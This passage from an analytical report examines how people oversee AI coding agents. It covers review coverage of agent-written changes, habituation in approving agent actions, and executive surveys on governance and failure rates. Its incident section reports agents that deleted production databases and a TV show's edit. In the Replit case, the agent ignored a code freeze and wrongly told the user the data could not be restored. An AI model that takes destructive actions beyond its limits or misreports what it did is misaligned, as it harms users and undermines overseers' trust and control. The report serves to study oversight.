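In every month, the median project reviewed almost all the changes it merged, so a minority of projects produced most of the unreviewed changes, and the fall from 50% was not typical. Developers on projects that skipped reviews also seemed to consider the risk, since they merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

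A larger problem is that this measure counts a change as reviewed even if the only person who looked at it was the one who asked the agent to write it. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The figures below are averages across projects for the whole period, so they differ from the monthly totals.

| Who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
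|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who wrote the change or asked the agent for it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether independent review is more common for agents' changes than for human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, and the last three rows for agents add up to 65.5% independent review, compared with 48.0% for human-written changes. If the agent is only a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25.4%.

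For internal controls, the lower figure is more useful. A clerk who tells an agent to pay the wrong supplier and then reviews the payment may approve it because of the same misunderstanding. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this. The clerk can still catch mistakes the agent made in following the instruction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes similar evidence that people who comment on agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently.

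### Accounts that merge hundreds of changes

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied the public projects of 224 companies and research groups that build AI, which might be expected to use agents most heavily. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed only if somebody other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks.

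Bodkin and colleagues could identify AI use only from traces such as an agent's signature, so many of the changes in their "non-AI" group probably involved AI too. In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of changes with detected AI use and 78.8% of the others. The gap almost disappeared, with figures of 78.1% and 78.2%, when they weighted projects by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes.

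Coverage was much lower for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters studied. Adding up the monthly counts shows how much these accounts affected the total.

| Merged changes | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| High-volume accounts | 49.3% | 22.3% |
| Everyone else | 77.4% | 76.9% |

Nearly all of the overall decline came from the high-volume accounts, whose share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. A manager who saw only the total might conclude that reviewers everywhere were becoming less strict, and choose the wrong fix.

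Most established projects didn't abandon review of these accounts either. At the 332 projects active in every quarter studied, coverage of high-volume accounts fell from 49% in early 2024 to about 34% in early 2026, then recovered to 46% the next quarter. About three-quarters of the high-volume changes in that last quarter were in other projects, where such accounts had merged almost nothing in early 2024. People reviewed only about 14% of those changes. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from newer or fast-growing projects that never introduced review, rather than from older projects that removed it.

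Agents may not have been responsible. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone, and an ordinary script that updates version numbers can also produce hundreds of changes. Reviewing each of those would be a poor use of time.

Among the changes that people did review, comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026 for changes without detected AI use and 1.44 for changes with it. But the average reviewed change also grew, from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups.

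Reviewers may have read the larger changes less closely. However, the line count includes automatically generated files, which nobody normally reads. The decline in comments per line is a reason to look for weaker checking, but its size is a poor estimate of how much checking weakened.

### Inside a company

Review habits in public projects may differ from those in private companies, where managers can set output targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had introduced a "2x mandate" for AI. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled.

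If that reviewer had previously approved work without comment ten times a month, the share of reviews with comments would have fallen from 23% to 13%. The reviewer would be commenting as often as before, but on a smaller share of the work, like the invoice approver with a growing queue.

Unlike the habituation study, this one includes some evidence about quality. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before, and developers who used more AI did not have a larger share of their changes reverted. The study presents this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

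A stable share of reverted changes is reassuring about faults that developers notice quickly, but less so about a hidden security flaw. The total number of failures can also rise while that share stays stable. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2%, it undoes 20, but if it doubles its output and reverts 1.9%, it undoes 38. Whether oversight has eroded depends on how much harm those extra faults could do.

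After the mandate, AI-written changes in the company also received about 9% more human comments than other changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. So reviewers don't always treat agents' work more casually, although they may discuss it more just because it is harder to understand.

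The company could not keep up by reviewing faster. Changes took longer to get through the whole process, and late in the study it began sending some to AI reviewers and approving some automatically. Someone who saw only the shorter waits for human review might think that reviewers had become more efficient, when the company had stopped sending them some of the changes.

### Oversight that pull requests don't show

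Developers also check agents before there is a pull request to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, in July and August 2025. The developers set limits in advance, for example by listing what the agent must not delete. They worked out a plan with the agent, often dividing the task into small pieces they could test separately. Some watched the agent work, though most rarely did. The developers reviewed the result afterwards.

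How closely developers reviewed an agent's work depended on what a mistake could damage. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. A drop in reviews could therefore be harmless if a team had started using agents for more prototypes.

Developers relied on plans and passing tests, but they also took a bigger risk by tending to trust agents most in the areas they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". A pull request would record this as a complete review, without showing that the reviewer was new to the language.

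These interviews covered a small group of heavy users, but the difficulty they described is common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Half required extra human review for high-risk changes, and only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in about the same way as others.

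### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Developers can also stop an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which then asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

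Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That would change how people oversee agents without necessarily weakening oversight. But experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start. The study of repeat reviewers avoids this last problem by comparing each person's earlier and later reviews.

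Giving an agent more freedom can also be a sign of skill, so a reduction in approvals does not necessarily indicate carelessness. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. These results are approximate because an AI model judged both expertise and success from transcripts.

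Later evidence from the same company suggests that approvals may be a weak check on agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention. Anthropic therefore also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests they were asked to approve.

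Only 13.6% of testers caught the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is more direct evidence of habituation than a rising approval rate, because everyone who approved the command was making a mistake. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee whose company's data was at risk.

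An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. For this kind of command, replacing human approval with the automatic check would strengthen oversight, even though oversight would seem to disappear if measured by counting human approvals. Anthropic made the check the default for individual and team plans in August 2026.

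Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it reports that business users of the automatic check submit about 25% more pull requests. The check looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, so it may not detect an error such as an agent's new checkout page charging customers the wrong price, which a code reviewer might catch.

### Three teams with the same record

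The different kinds of change can produce the same numbers. Suppose a team merges 100 agent-written changes a month, which together contain 100 faults when they reach its reviewers. The reviewers find 80 and write one comment about each. A year later the team merges 200 changes a month, and the reviewers approve all of them but still write 80 comments. At least three explanations would fit these figures.

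| What happened | Faults reaching reviewers | Faults they find | Faults they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling coverage: they read half of the changes as carefully as before and approve the rest unread | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Falling depth: they read every change, but half as effectively | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| A shift to other checks: better instructions and automatic monitoring remove half of the faults first, and they read everything as carefully as before | 100 | 80 | 20 |

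In each case, comments per change have halved and a person has approved every change. Planting faults after the automatic checks would distinguish the cases, because reviewers would catch about 40% of the faults in the first two cases and 80% in the third. In the case of falling coverage, they would also catch almost none of the faults in changes they approved without reading.

Even if the studies here could distinguish these cases, they would not show whether competition was responsible, because none compares people who face strong competition with people who face little. The company's 2x mandate put pressure on its developers, but managers might want twice as much software whether or not they feared a rival. Anthropic's data cover users of its product but do not include how competitive their employers' markets are.

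The public projects could provide a useful comparison, because some belong to companies with many rivals and others to volunteers with no customers to lose. If the volunteers reduced their checking as much as the companies did for changes of similar risk, habituation or the volume of changes would explain the decline better than competition.

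## Surveys: pressure, controls and project failure rates

Review records can show that a team is checking less, but not whether its managers were worried about competitors. Several surveys in 2026 asked managers about this directly. Most of the sponsors sell advice, audits or software for the problems their surveys describe, which gives them a reason to ask about problems and to summarise the replies dramatically. The answers may still be true, but the exact wording matters.

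### Where the pressure comes from

Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that executives feel hurried by rivals. The accounting and advisory firm surveyed 950 senior leaders in ten industries between 23 February and 18 March. They named competitors' moves as the biggest external pressure to adopt AI, which supports the first claim, that rivalry speeds adoption. But a firm could rank competitors first among external pressures and still have bought its agents mainly to cut costs. The sample is also unusual, because 200 of the 950 respondents worked in asset management or private equity.

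In Avalara's *Agents of Change* (2026), 92% of the finance leaders surveyed felt career pressure to show that their company's investment in AI agents was paying off, and half called that pressure significant. Avalara, which sells AI agents for tax compliance, commissioned the survey. It ran from 15 to 22 June and covered 1,505 finance leaders in the US, the UK, India and Australia, all at companies that had deployed, piloted or evaluated agents in the past year. The career pressure they reported doesn't necessarily come from competition, since a board could apply it even at a monopoly.

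Avalara also found that 71% felt pressure mostly or entirely about speed, while 7% felt it mostly or entirely about governance. The press release headline reported this as only 7% of organisations prioritising governance over speed. Feeling pressure is different from setting priorities, since a manager under pressure to move fast may still refuse to drop a check.

In the second quarter of 2026, Deloitte, which also sells consulting, surveyed 200 finance chiefs at North American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Fifty-nine percent said the biggest challenge in building a company-wide AI governance framework was balancing pressure to deploy quickly against managing risk. They evidently feel a conflict, but their answer doesn't show whether speed or risk management usually takes priority, or whether the pressure comes from competitors.

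In one survey that did connect competition with approvals, 87% of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue said AI initiatives needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. The same share of all respondents wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The research company Vanson Bourne collected the answers, which Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. The article names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

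Among respondents who wanted faster authorisation, 91% also wanted more effective controls, which implies a figure of only about 60% among everyone else. Managers who feel hurried may therefore be more worried about controls than other managers. But some respondents may agree with almost any statement put to them, which would produce the same pattern. Questions about priorities are less prone to this problem. In response to those, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

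### Bypassing a control to meet a deadline

In September, EY (2026), another accounting and consulting firm, released the best survey evidence for the third claim, that pressure weakens controls. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises the answers of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Although 98% had a formal AI governance policy, 47% acknowledged that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives the same 47%.

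This result is more informative than a general complaint about speed, because these companies had a control and skipped it to save time. However, a company that skipped one review in a hundred counts the same as one that skips them every week. The deadline could also have come from a chief executive's promise to investors rather than a competitor's launch. Even a random sample of 202 answers would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

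The answers in EY's other surveys depend a lot on the question. In March, EY (2026) reported that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive AI vetting. CIO Dive, covering the same poll of 500 US leaders, wrote that they prioritised speed over "AI governance". But a firm can have good governance without exhaustive vetting, just as federal payment offices could protect public money by examining a sample of small invoices. In December, EY (2026) reported that senior leaders were willing to accept slower rollouts and higher overheads to protect their data and govern autonomous systems.

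### How many controls are missing

Surveys that ask about controls usually find many missing. Deloitte reported in January 2026 that 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and records of an agent's full chain of actions. A company that had two of these, or that had barely started using agents, might not call its governance mature. The other 79% therefore aren't all running agents without controls, and the figure doesn't show how many had removed any.

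In Avalara's survey, 30% of finance leaders worked at companies that had not updated their control framework for agents in the past year. According to the notes to the press release, this group is made up of 17% whose companies had updated it 13 to 23 months earlier, 9% whose companies had done so "within the last two years", 2% whose companies had last done so more than two years earlier, and 2% whose companies were updating it at the time. A framework from 14 months ago could be out of date, given how quickly agents have changed, but it might also cover the company's agents adequately.

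Similarly, 76% had no dedicated expertise in the finance department on how their agents work. That includes 20% who relied on their company's own IT team, which may be sensible, 20% who were trying to hire or train somebody, 20% who relied on the vendor, and 16% who had nobody responsible. Relying on vendors is more worrying when companies don't check them carefully, and 29% of respondents relied mainly on the vendor's reputation and existing contract terms.

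Even so, 53% were very confident that they could explain an agent's actions to an auditor or regulator. This means at least 29% of respondents were very confident without having dedicated expertise in their department. Some could ask IT for an explanation, but others may have been overconfident, like the pilots who remembered confirming signals that had never appeared.

Some companies also struggle to stop AI agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of companies surveyed by the technology news site VentureBeat could not stop such spending in real time. In EY's September survey, 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems, which they would need to do before stopping them.

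### Most payments still need a person

Missing controls matter less if companies give agents little authority. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* highlights an Avalara finding that fits poorly with the idea that companies are adopting agents recklessly to keep up with competitors. In six of seven financial processes, fewer than 15% of leaders let agents act autonomously, with people reviewing only exceptions. The share was 11% for paying invoices. In every process, the most common arrangement was for the agent to recommend an action and a person to approve it.

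*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study with no product to sell, found similar caution among organisations that were using agents. It reports that 68% of agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The study covers only agents that reached production. If companies were more likely to abandon badly controlled agents, these figures would make agents in general look better controlled than they were.

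The amount of authority that companies seem to give agents varies enormously with the question.

| What respondents said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may execute high-stakes decisions without human review | Grant Thornton | 5% |
| Agents handle invoices autonomously, and people review exceptions | Avalara | 11% |
| AI may act within set rules without routine review, or finish a process without approval | Pogorelec | 54–59%, depending on the kind of AI |

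EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) adds a fourth figure, from a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and the research company Oxford Economics. In that survey, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities covering most or all of their agents. The 41% is about eight times Grant Thornton's 5%, although "material" and "high-stakes" decisions sound similar. The gap may partly reflect wording, since Grant Thornton's ruled out human review, while a manager may still check a material decision after an agent makes it. Some companies may also have loosened their rules during the year.

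Two surveys offer weak evidence of such loosening in finance. In September 2025, PYMNTS Intelligence (2025) found no finance chiefs ready to give agents substantial or full autonomy. Nine months later, between 10% and 19% of Avalara's respondents let agents act autonomously, depending on the process. However, Avalara surveyed only companies that had at least evaluated agents, whereas PYMNTS also included companies with no plans to use them. This difference could account for much of the change.

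None of these surveys measures how carefully people carry out the approvals, and records of reviews suggest that care can decline with repetition.

### Companies that have gone further report better controls

Grant Thornton found that 74% of organisations with fully integrated AI were very confident that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, compared with 7% of those still piloting AI. We would expect the opposite if companies adopted agents first and neglected the controls. Fully integrated organisations were also more likely to report revenue growth from AI (58% compared with 15%).

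The company attributes the pattern to good governance, which it says lets organisations scale AI faster. It describes the groups as stages that an organisation passes through, but it surveyed each organisation only once, so the groups contain different organisations. The pattern could arise even if no organisation ever improved its controls.

A hypothetical group of 100 firms is running pilots, and 20 of them have good controls. If 15 of those 20 go on to full integration but only 5 of the other 80 do, then 75% of the fully integrated firms have good controls, compared with 6% of the 80 firms still running pilots. These figures nearly match Grant Thornton's, although no firm in the example changed its controls. Weak controls make full integration less likely in this example, perhaps because a firm's lawyers or customers object.

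Either explanation counts against the third claim in its simplest form, and fits the theory that selection favours organisations that can account for what they do. However, executives who are confident of passing an audit might still fail one, and those who describe their company's AI as fully integrated may be overrating both its integration and its governance. Grant Thornton also found large disagreements within management. Regulatory and compliance uncertainty around agents concerned 54% of chief operating officers but only 20% of technology chiefs, so a survey that reached more technology chiefs would make companies look less worried.

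Grant Thornton's survey found that 78% of executives lacked strong confidence in passing an audit, a group that could include people who were fairly confident. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* made the result sound more alarming by reporting that nearly eight in ten said their company "couldn't pass" an audit.

EY (2025) also linked controls with better results, in an earlier survey of 975 senior leaders conducted in August and September 2025. Companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. Successful companies can afford more monitoring, so the monitoring may not have caused the gains. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that careful companies usually fall behind.

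### Did companies become more cautious in the summer of 2026?

Repeated surveys could show whether controls are getting weaker or stronger. Every month, VentureBeat asks its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live production systems without human review if automated tests approve the change. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing this or planning to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

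The fall probably wasn't due to chance alone. About 118 of August's 140 respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents. If both months' respondents had been random samples of that size, chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in a thousand tries.

A change in seniority doesn't explain it either. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In July, 88% of them were willing to do without human review, and the overall figure implies roughly 65% among the other respondents. If neither group had changed its answers, the larger share of final decision-makers in August would have raised the overall figure slightly, to about 77%. Plumb also reports that the figure among final decision-makers fell to 61%.

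The samples could have differed in other ways, though, because participants in both chose to take part, and VentureBeat didn't follow the same organisations from month to month. Other answers changed too quickly to be believable as changes in company practice. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. The share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation was only one in twenty in June, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and nearly three times that in July, according to its *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. The more likely explanation is that different kinds of companies answered each month.

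The June survey also doesn't fit the apparent trend. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports 66% for that month, from 157 respondents, although that figure may include organisations without autonomous agents. With June included, the series is 66%, 75% and 56%, which looks more like instability than a steady move towards caution. Plumb acknowledges that the results may not reflect the wider market, but still describes "a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations", which two separate samples can't establish.

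The headline figure also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some low-risk changes without human review, and another 24% were working towards this. The 32% is more useful for judging oversight, but those organisations have not necessarily weakened their controls, since automatic tests may catch more faults than a tired reviewer would.

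VentureBeat's July report found that companies whose tests had let a bad agent through were the most likely to remove people from the process. If the failures came first, this would be evidence for the fourth claim, that losses don't make firms restore their checks. But companies that give agents the most freedom also have the most opportunities for a test to miss a bad one, so the freedom may have come first.

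### Where the failure rates come from

Executives who want to slow down often cite the high failure rate of AI projects. The four figures cited most often measure such different things that they can't meaningfully be averaged or used to confirm one another.

The most famous failure rate, 95%, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated custom or task-specific tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached successful use, meaning a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

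On these numbers, the 95% includes the 80% of organisations that had never run a pilot. Of those that had, one in four succeeded. The same report put successful use of general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT at 40%. Later writers often omit these details. For example, *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026) states that nearly 95% of AI pilots never reach production.

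NANDA's researchers also finished in June 2025, which may have been too soon to judge many pilots. DataRobot (2026), which sells software for building agents, puts the average time to production at 7.3 months. A pilot that began in January 2025 and took that long would have counted as unsuccessful in June, even though it went into use in August.

The figure of "more than 80%" is older and is supported by even less evidence. Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry (2024) attributed it only to "some estimates" in a report for RAND, a research organisation, on why AI projects fail. Their own interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers were about the causes of failure and can't produce a failure rate. A year earlier, Bojinov had written in *Harvard Business Review* that "some estimates" put the rate as high as 80%. Both statements predate most companies' use of agents.

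In a 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe, 42% said their company had abandoned most of its AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. This is a share of companies, not projects, so it includes a company that dropped both of its two pilots but not one that dropped 18 of its 40. S&P Global also reported that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept.

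Only one of the four figures is specifically about agents, and it is a forecast. In June 2025 Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner published the forecast with a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll covered how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had cancelled.

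| Figure | Date | Share of what | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (NANDA) | July 2025 | Organisations, including those that ran no pilot | No custom or task-specific tool with a marked, lasting benefit |
| More than 80% (RAND) | August 2024 | AI projects, with no sample given | No definition attached to the estimate |
| 42% (S&P Global) | March 2025 | Companies | Dropping most AI initiatives before production |
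| Over 40% (Gartner) | June 2025 | Agent projects up to the end of 2027 | Cancellation, as a forecast |

### Newer and larger surveys

More recent figures vary just as widely. A study by HFS Research and the cloud company Rackspace, described in EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* (2026), found that 33% of companies said their main AI programme had met or exceeded its business case. More companies reported productivity gains (58%) than measurable revenue growth (21%). The other 67% shouldn't all count as failures, because a programme can miss an ambitious target and still be worth having.

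Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, found in *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* that half of agent projects were in production for limited uses and another 23% were in mature use across a whole company. Among Avalara's respondents, 38% reported returns from agents at scale, 50% reported limited returns, and 12% had seen no clear return or thought it too early to tell. The failure rate could therefore be 12% if success means any return, 27% if it means reaching production, 67% if it means meeting the business case, or 95% if it means achieving a marked and lasting benefit.

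Academic and official surveys sample firms more carefully. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Firms expected larger effects over the next three years, including a 1.4% rise in productivity.

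This gives reason to doubt that firms without AI are already falling far behind. But it isn't an 80% failure rate, since many of these firms used AI only lightly and could hardly have expected a measurable effect. Some may also have been in the early dip of a J-curve. The Census Bureau and European surveys described earlier also have well-chosen samples, but their reported results cover only use and investment. They can show how fast AI is spreading, but not how many agent projects companies have stopped or why.

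### What a dropped pilot says about a firm

A pilot is supposed to end if the agent doesn't work well enough. Suppose a firm pilots 100 agents, of which 30 are worth using. A careful review stops 90% of the bad ones and mistakenly stops 10% of the good ones, so the firm drops 66 pilots. Another firm pilots the same agents, but its hasty review stops only 30% of the bad ones and the same 10% of the good ones, so it drops 24.

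| Firm | Pilots dropped | Good agents in use | Bad agents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 66 | 27 | 7 |
| Hasty review | 24 | 27 | 49 |
| Careful review of better candidates, 70 of them good | 34 | 63 | 3 |

The usual measure gives the careful firm a failure rate of 66% and the hasty firm 24%, although the hasty firm deploys seven times as many bad agents. A low abandonment rate is a good sign only if the firm chose its pilots well, as the third firm did. A high rate may mean that a firm stops bad projects, starts too many of them, or both.

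Some surveys suggest that reviews do stop or change projects. In EY's September survey, according to Neely, 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. The same article cites an IBM survey in which 77% of technology executives said adoption was outpacing governance. The OneTrust and IBM findings can both be true if companies review some projects properly and never review others. Salesforce's *New Research*, a survey of 865 finance leaders, found that security and governance were among the main reasons adoption remained cautious.

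The reason for dropping a pilot matters for the second claim, that imitation leads firms to adopt more than known returns justify. If a firm started a pilot because its competitors had one, then dropped it after seeing the results, it wasted the cost of the pilot but didn't over-adopt in a lasting way. The rise from 17% to 42% in S&P Global's survey could mean that more firms were starting unpromising projects, or that they had become quicker to stop them. It would be more worrying if firms continued failing projects to avoid admitting that they had fallen behind, and a survey of abandonment would count those projects as successes.

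Stopping a pilot also costs a firm much less than a failure that puts it out of business. In the earlier example of selection, firms with weak controls had a 2% chance of ruin each year. Replacing that figure with a project failure rate of 42% or 95% would make careless firms vanish almost immediately, but none of the four well-known figures measures company closures. A firm that drops nine of its ten pilots can still make a profit on the tenth, and a single agent can empty the bank account of a firm that had reported no failed projects.

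## Incidents, reversals and who bore the cost

Automated systems could ruin a company quickly well before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a mistake in updating its software, which did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published a detailed account of Knight's controls in 2013. Accounts of AI agents' failures are rarely so complete, and most come from a customer's complaint, leaked documents or the company's own reply.

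### An update that nobody checked

Knight was preparing its software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. According to the SEC's order, a technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed an eighth, which still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old code kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them. Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

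Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop the trading once the firm had taken on too much risk. An invoice agent with no second approver, no spending limit and a log that nobody reads would have the same gaps.

Knight bore nearly all of the loss. The SEC's $12 million fine added less than 3% to it, investors had to rescue the company with $400 million, and Knight merged with a competitor the next year. In the earlier model, a firm that bears the full cost of a failure pays for a lot of checking. Knight had not paid for a second person to review an update, and low liability can't explain why. Its managers probably underestimated the risk, even though the firm had lost about $7.5 million ten months earlier by mistakenly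 trading on test data. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without examining its controls more broadly.

### Agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was running a 12-day experiment with an agent made by the software company Replit. The agent deleted his production database, which holds the live data that a working product uses. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, but only as an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

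Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Lemkin lost time and some trust in the product, while Replit paid for the new safeguards. The database separation was a new control, not one that Replit had previously removed. Because Replit supplies the software, it could add the control for all its customers at once.

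Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that another coding agent, Cursor, wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. In October an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a Swedish reality competition show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server and erased months of work. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, also describes the loss of the final cut. A copy stored where the agent couldn't reach it would have greatly reduced the damage in either case.

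Some firms may have learned from Replit despite these repeated failures. Those that tightened their agents' access after reading about Lemkin's database would have had fewer accidents, but the accidents they avoided would not have been in the news.

### Two disputes at Amazon

Amazon, which has more experience running large computer systems than almost any other company, had a similar problem in December 2025. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, four people familiar with the matter said that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours.

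Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It says the event was extremely limited, affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage at the cloud business.

A person with the same access could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but access limits are internal controls, so Amazon's explanation also describes an agent working under weak controls. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that an engineer could previously let an agent change some of those systems without a colleague's approval.

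The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week of March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages referred to a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed AI-assisted changes among their features. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that one contributing factor was a new use of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

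Roytburg reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Whoever did so may have been trying to protect Amazon's AI products, or may have been correcting a mistaken draft. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the error have a broader impact than they should have.

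Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, but The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the company added "controlled friction" to software changes on about 335 critical retail systems. Both statements can be true if the new rules covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. The reset was temporary, so it is weaker evidence of a lasting correction than mandatory peer review at the cloud business is.

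Amazon and the independent sellers who use its site lost sales while customers couldn't check out. Sellers can't inspect Amazon's approval rules and have few comparable places to sell, so the threat of losing sellers is unlikely to have much effect on those rules.

### When companies brought people back

Firms have corrected problems in customer service differently, by bringing back staff instead of adding a technical limit. The AI systems in these cases mostly answered questions, so they had less freedom than an agent that can change a database. But cutting staff can also remove the person who would have noticed and corrected a wrong answer.

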